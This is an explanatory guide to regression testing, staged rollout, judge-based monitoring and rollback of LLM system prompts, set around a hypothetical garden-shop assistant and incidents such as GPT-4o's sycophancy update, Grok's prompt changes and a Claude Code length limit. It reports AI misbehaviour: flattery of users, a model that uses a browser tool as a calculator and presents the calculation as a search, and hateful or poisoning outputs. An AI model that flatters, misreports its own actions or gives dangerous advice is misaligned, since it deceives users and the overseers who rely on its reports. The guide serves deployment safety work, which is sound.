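The judge can fail a severe case by mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the shop should expect about four false alarms in 400 runs. A flag should therefore put the release on hold until a person has read the response. The review takes minutes and lets the shop keep a strict rule without rejecting prompts because of the judge's errors.

Once a person has confirmed a failure, it is real, even if it happens rarely. The shop then has to decide how rare is rare enough. Suppose it would accept a prompt that fails on 0.1% of severe runs but not one that fails on 2%. If the runs are independent, these are the chances that each prompt passes:

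| Rule for 400 runs | Prompt that fails 0.1% of the time | Prompt that fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 67% | 0.03% |
| No failures, or one failure followed by 400 clean runs | 85% | 0.03% |
| At most one failure | 94% | 0.3% |
| At most two failures | 99% | 1.3% |

The second rule is a good compromise because it gives a sound prompt another chance but lets through almost no more bad prompts than the strictest rule. The shop must allow only one retest and write this down in advance, or it will again be rerunning the gate until the prompt passes. The retest should also include extra runs of the case that failed. If that case fails again, the prompt probably has a specific weakness, and the shop shouldn't overlook it because of good results on the other 39 cases.

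These calculations apply only to the 40 cases in the set. By the formula for zero failures, 400 clean runs put the failure rate on those cases below about 0.75%, but they provide little information about attacks the shop hasn't thought of. Adding severe cases would help cover more attacks but also make a chance failure more likely, so the set should contain only cases where one bad answer could do serious harm, and a false discount belongs with the ordinary cases.

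A strict rule can also keep a worse prompt in service. If the current prompt fails on 2% of severe runs and the new one on 0.5%, the new prompt fails a quarter as often, but it has only a 13% chance of getting through 400 runs without a failure. The shop should therefore run the current prompt on the severe cases too. If both prompts fail, rejecting the new one doesn't protect users. The shop could release it with a filter that blocks the dangerous answers, or stop the assistant from discussing poisons until it has a better repair.

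## Release, monitoring and rollback

The release gate tests a prompt on cases that the developer has collected or invented, but customers will ask other things. Developers therefore often put a new prompt into service in stages:

| Stage | What the garden shop does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied traffic | Sends copies of real messages to the new prompt, but shows customers only the old prompt's responses | Cut-off responses, higher costs, new refusals of real questions | How customers react |
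| Small share | Lets the new prompt answer 10% of customers | Complaints, and faults that take several turns to appear | Rare harms |
| Comparison | Measures both groups of customers over the same days | Changes in common behaviour | Behaviour that nobody measures |
| Full release | Uses the new prompt for everyone | Harms too rare for the trial | Harms that neither the judge nor a customer reports |
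| Return to the old version | Restores the previous prompt | Whether the new prompt caused a fault | A second cause that is still active |

Zhou recommends the first stage for high-risk uses, and wants limited releases to have stopping criteria that the team sets in advance.

### Copied traffic

The copies can also come from stored conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next response, and used automated judges to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same judges on its real conversations. The garden shop could test a new prompt in the same way.

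OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) describes a method that replays conversations to forecast how often behaviours will occur. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The paper also compares the method with testing on prompts that had caused misbehaviour before, which is close to a regression set. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the old prompts. A collection of past failures may therefore be a poor predictor of how often a fault will occur in ordinary use.

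For GPT-5.4, however, the replay forecast rates no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Tools are a particular problem. If the shop's assistant can reserve stock, a copied message must not reserve the same pot twice, so the developer has to replace the tool with an imitation. In a separate test on coding tasks, OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools. At first, a model used to tell real runs from simulated ones rarely mistook a simulated run for a real one. Once the imitating model had access to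 the original files and a record of earlier tool calls, the simulated runs passed as real 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable.

Copied traffic also can't show how a customer would have replied to the new prompt's responses. If the new prompt makes the assistant ask whether the customer has pets before it recommends slug pellets, the stored conversation contains only the customer's reaction to the old response, so the test has to stop after the question. The shop could therefore miss an attack that builds up over several turns and succeeds later.

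### A small share of users

The shop should run the old and new prompts at the same time and assign customers to them at random. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. If the shop compared the new prompt in May with the old one in April, it might blame the new prompt for refusals caused by the start of the greenfly season.

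A small trial can detect changes in common behaviour. If the new prompt raises the share of conversations with refusals from 3% to 5%, the shop needs about 1,500 conversations under each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 conversations a day and 10% of customers in the trial, collecting enough conversations under the new prompt takes 15 days.

Rare harms are much harder to find. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that it doesn't appear in 5,000 is

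(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 61%

The shop's trial would take 50 days to reach 5,000 conversations, and would still probably miss the harm. The shop would need about 30,000 conversations, or 300 days, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To tell whether the new prompt has doubled the rate of harm from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, it would need about 235,000 conversations under each prompt.

These figures hold only if someone recognises the harm. If the shop relied on complaints and only one harmed customer in ten complained, it would have a 95% chance of receiving no complaints during those 5,000 conversations.

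*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate risks at a larger scale than the test. Each query has a probability, which may be tiny, of producing the harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, but a forecast based on current queries can't account for new kinds of attack.

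The shop's stopping rule could end the trial immediately after one confirmed case of poisoning instructions, but it should wait for the planned 1,500 conversations before comparing refusals. Checking refusals every day and stopping at the first bad result would make it too likely that the trial ends because of random variation.

### Why most alerts are false

After full release, a judge can read every conversation and raise an alert when it finds a harmful response. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and that the judge catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones:

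| | Conversations | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though this judge is better than most judges in the published tests. Reading all the alerts at two minutes each would take about 336 hours.

The number of alerts is also a poor measure of safety. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, total alerts would rise to 10,188, an increase of less than 1%. False alerts alone typically vary by about 100 from one million conversations to the next, so the increase would be hard to notice. But if a new prompt made the assistant explain its refusals, and the judge's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.2%, the shop would get about 2,000 extra alerts with no extra harm.

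A second judge can check the first one's alerts. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would keep 90 of the real alerts and about 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alerts would be real. In practice, judges often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Raising the threshold for an alert also reduces false alarms, but the judge will miss more harmful responses.

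Monitoring is easier for a small business because it has fewer conversations. At 1,000 conversations a day, the garden shop would have about three harmful conversations and 300 false alerts in a month. Its staff could review nearly everything the judge flagged by reading ten alerts a day.

### Turning alerts into new cases

A company with 10,000 alerts has to choose which ones people read. It could review every alert about a severe harm and a random sample of the rest. A random 1,000 of the 10,094 alerts would contain about nine of the 95 real ones. Reviewers also need to read some conversations that triggered no alert, for the same reason as before release.

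OpenAI has used models to find chats in which the user's sentiment got worse, then examine whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These chats were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the company's published rules for its models. That helps, but if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, doubling the rate only raises it to one in 5,000. Worsening sentiment is also a better guide to wrong refusals and bad advice than to successful attacks, because a user who wanted poisoning instructions and got them has no reason to be unhappy.

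Suppose a customer asks the garden shop for a mulch that will keep her dog off the flower beds, and the assistant recommends cocoa shells, which are poisonous to dogs. No attacker was involved, so the red-team probes missed this fault. The judge raises an alert and two reviewers confirm the failure. The developer then does the following:

1. Replaces the customer's personal details and stores the product page, the prompt and the model version.
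2. Reruns the case 20 times to see how often it fails.
3. Writes down the required behaviour, which is to warn about the danger and suggest another mulch.
4. Adds a harmless look-alike, in which a customer without pets asks about cocoa shells and the assistant should recommend them.
5. Searches other conversations for cocoa shells, in case the judge missed similar advice.

A false alarm also gives the shop a human-labelled example for measuring the judge's errors. When the assistant wrongly refuses a harmless request, that request becomes a new test case that the assistant must answer. Reviewers should check the customer's text for forged ratings or instructions before it reaches the optimiser.

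### Going back to the old prompt

To restore an old prompt, the developer needs its exact text and the model version, settings and tools used with it. If the fault disappears after the rollback, the new prompt probably contributed to it. If the fault continues, the developer should check what else changed.

Restoring the old prompt doesn't undo a promised discount or remove a false memory the assistant has already saved. It also brings back the failures that the new prompt had fixed. Suppose version 13 stops the assistant from answering the cat-poisoning request but makes it refuse half of all questions about greenfly. Returning to version 12 restores both the greenfly advice and the poisoning instructions. The shop may do better to delete only the line that causes the refusals, or to put a filter in front of version 12 until it has a proper repair. Either option needs a quick run of the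 severe cases before release.

### Changes that require a new test

An assistant's behaviour can change while its safety instructions stay the same. The shop should rerun the regression set after any of these changes:

| Change | Possible fault at the garden shop |
|---|---|
| Model version | The new model applies the discount rule so literally that it won't mention genuine offers |
| Model settings | A lower length limit cuts off the warning about pets |
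| Retrieved documents, or the way the search ranks them | The assistant reads the label of the wrong pesticide |
| Tools | A new order search returns another customer's address |
| Other prompt edits | A request for shorter responses removes safety warnings |
| Surrounding software | A program adds old instructions to the prompt |

A new model may need a new prompt. Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, expect the prompt work after a change of model to take about as much effort as it did for the original application, though they didn't measure this. Willison notes that lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' results worse, and that Anthropic recently cut the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, by 80%. After a change of model, the shop should therefore test whether it can remove old rules as well as whether it needs new ones.

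Retrieved documents can change without anyone at the company editing them. In July 2025 xAI found that its Grok 4 model, when a user asked for its surname, searched the web because it didn't have one. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the search picked up a viral meme about an earlier failure, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt in response. A regression test using copies of web pages saved before the meme could not have caught this. The shop needs stored pages to check old repairs, and a separate run with live search to find new problems.

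Providers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, reports that some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 got worse responses for 56.5 hours in August 2025. The cause was an update to the software that runs the model, which Anthropic later reversed. A developer who had specified the exact model version would still have been affected. A weekly test at a set time would have had about a one in three chance of running during those 56.5 hours. A daily test would have run at least twice, but might still have missed the fault because it affected only some requests. Zhou recommends rerunning selected tests on the live system at intervals, even when the developer hasn't changed anything.

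### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o went through most of these stages before its release. According to OpenAI, the offline tests generally looked good and the small number of users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI put more weight on the positive results and released it on 24 and 25 April 2025.

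The trial measured approval, for example through thumbs-up ratings, and people often approve of flattery, so adding more users would not have fixed this flaw. OpenAI had also added these ratings to the model's training, which probably made the flattery worse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because the training and the trial shared this weakness, the trial could not act as an independent check.

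After two days of monitoring, OpenAI decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It first edited the system prompt, then fully rolled back the model. The case shows that a prompt edit can be a fast first response, but OpenAI doesn't report how much the edit helped.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so a larger regression set of the same kinds of tests would probably have missed the fault. A few dozen sycophancy cases might have been enough. For example, a user could describe a reckless plan, and the model would have to point out the danger to pass. If the old model had passed these cases and the new one had failed them, the fault would have been a regression in the strict sense. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says that it may now block a release because of experts' concerns, even when the metrics look good.

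### xAI's changes to Grok

xAI's incidents in 2025 had different causes. In February, according to PolitiFact, users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok so that it wouldn't name Elon Musk, who runs xAI, in responses about people who spread misinformation. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change, as it did the incident on 14 May, The Decoder (2025) reported.

In May, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its prompt, bypassing xAI's review process. A test with 20 ordinary questions would probably have revealed the problem, so the size of the regression set hardly mattered. According to the statement in VentureBeat, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. A regression set can help in a case like this only if it runs automatically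 on the live assistant and the person editing the prompt can't switch it off.

The July incident was harder to test for. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's public prompt to encourage politically incorrect claims. A few days later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI attributed the posts to a separate change on the night of 7 July, when an update to other software added a set of old instructions. The instructions were active for 16 hours, despite the monitoring xAI had promised in May.

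xAI found the cause with ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what each part does. It identified three lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. Together they made Grok continue the hateful views in a thread instead of rejecting them.

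The last two lines could seem harmless to a reviewer, and testing thousands of single questions might not have exposed the fault, because it depended on what other users had already written. The regression set needed whole threads with extremist posts. It also needed to run on the complete system, since testing only the approved prompt would have missed the added instructions. The garden shop can guard against the same mistake by logging the exact text that reaches the model and comparing it with the approved version after every software update.

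### A length limit in Claude Code

In April 2026, one line in a system prompt made Claude Code worse at programming. The problem was lower quality rather than dangerous responses or refusals, but Anthropic's account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, is unusually detailed. It explains that the company's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write too much, so the company told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail.

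Anthropic released the line on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing found no regressions. Users were already complaining about Claude Code, and while investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

A larger regression set could have caught this fault, since a broader one did. It would have needed the right kind of cases and enough of them. If 10% of results change between two prompts, a developer needs about 860 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points. Anthropic doesn't report the number of cases or the uncertainty of its result, but the same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

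Monitoring had also been slow to separate this problem from two others. Since March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning and introduced a bug that made the model forget its earlier reasoning. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the faults. Some of its staff weren't using the public version of the program.

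Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce quality will also go through a longer trial and a gradual release. For the garden shop, the easiest of these precautions is to release one change at a time and record when each customer first received it. If complaints rise a week later, the shop can check whether they come mainly from customers with the new prompt.
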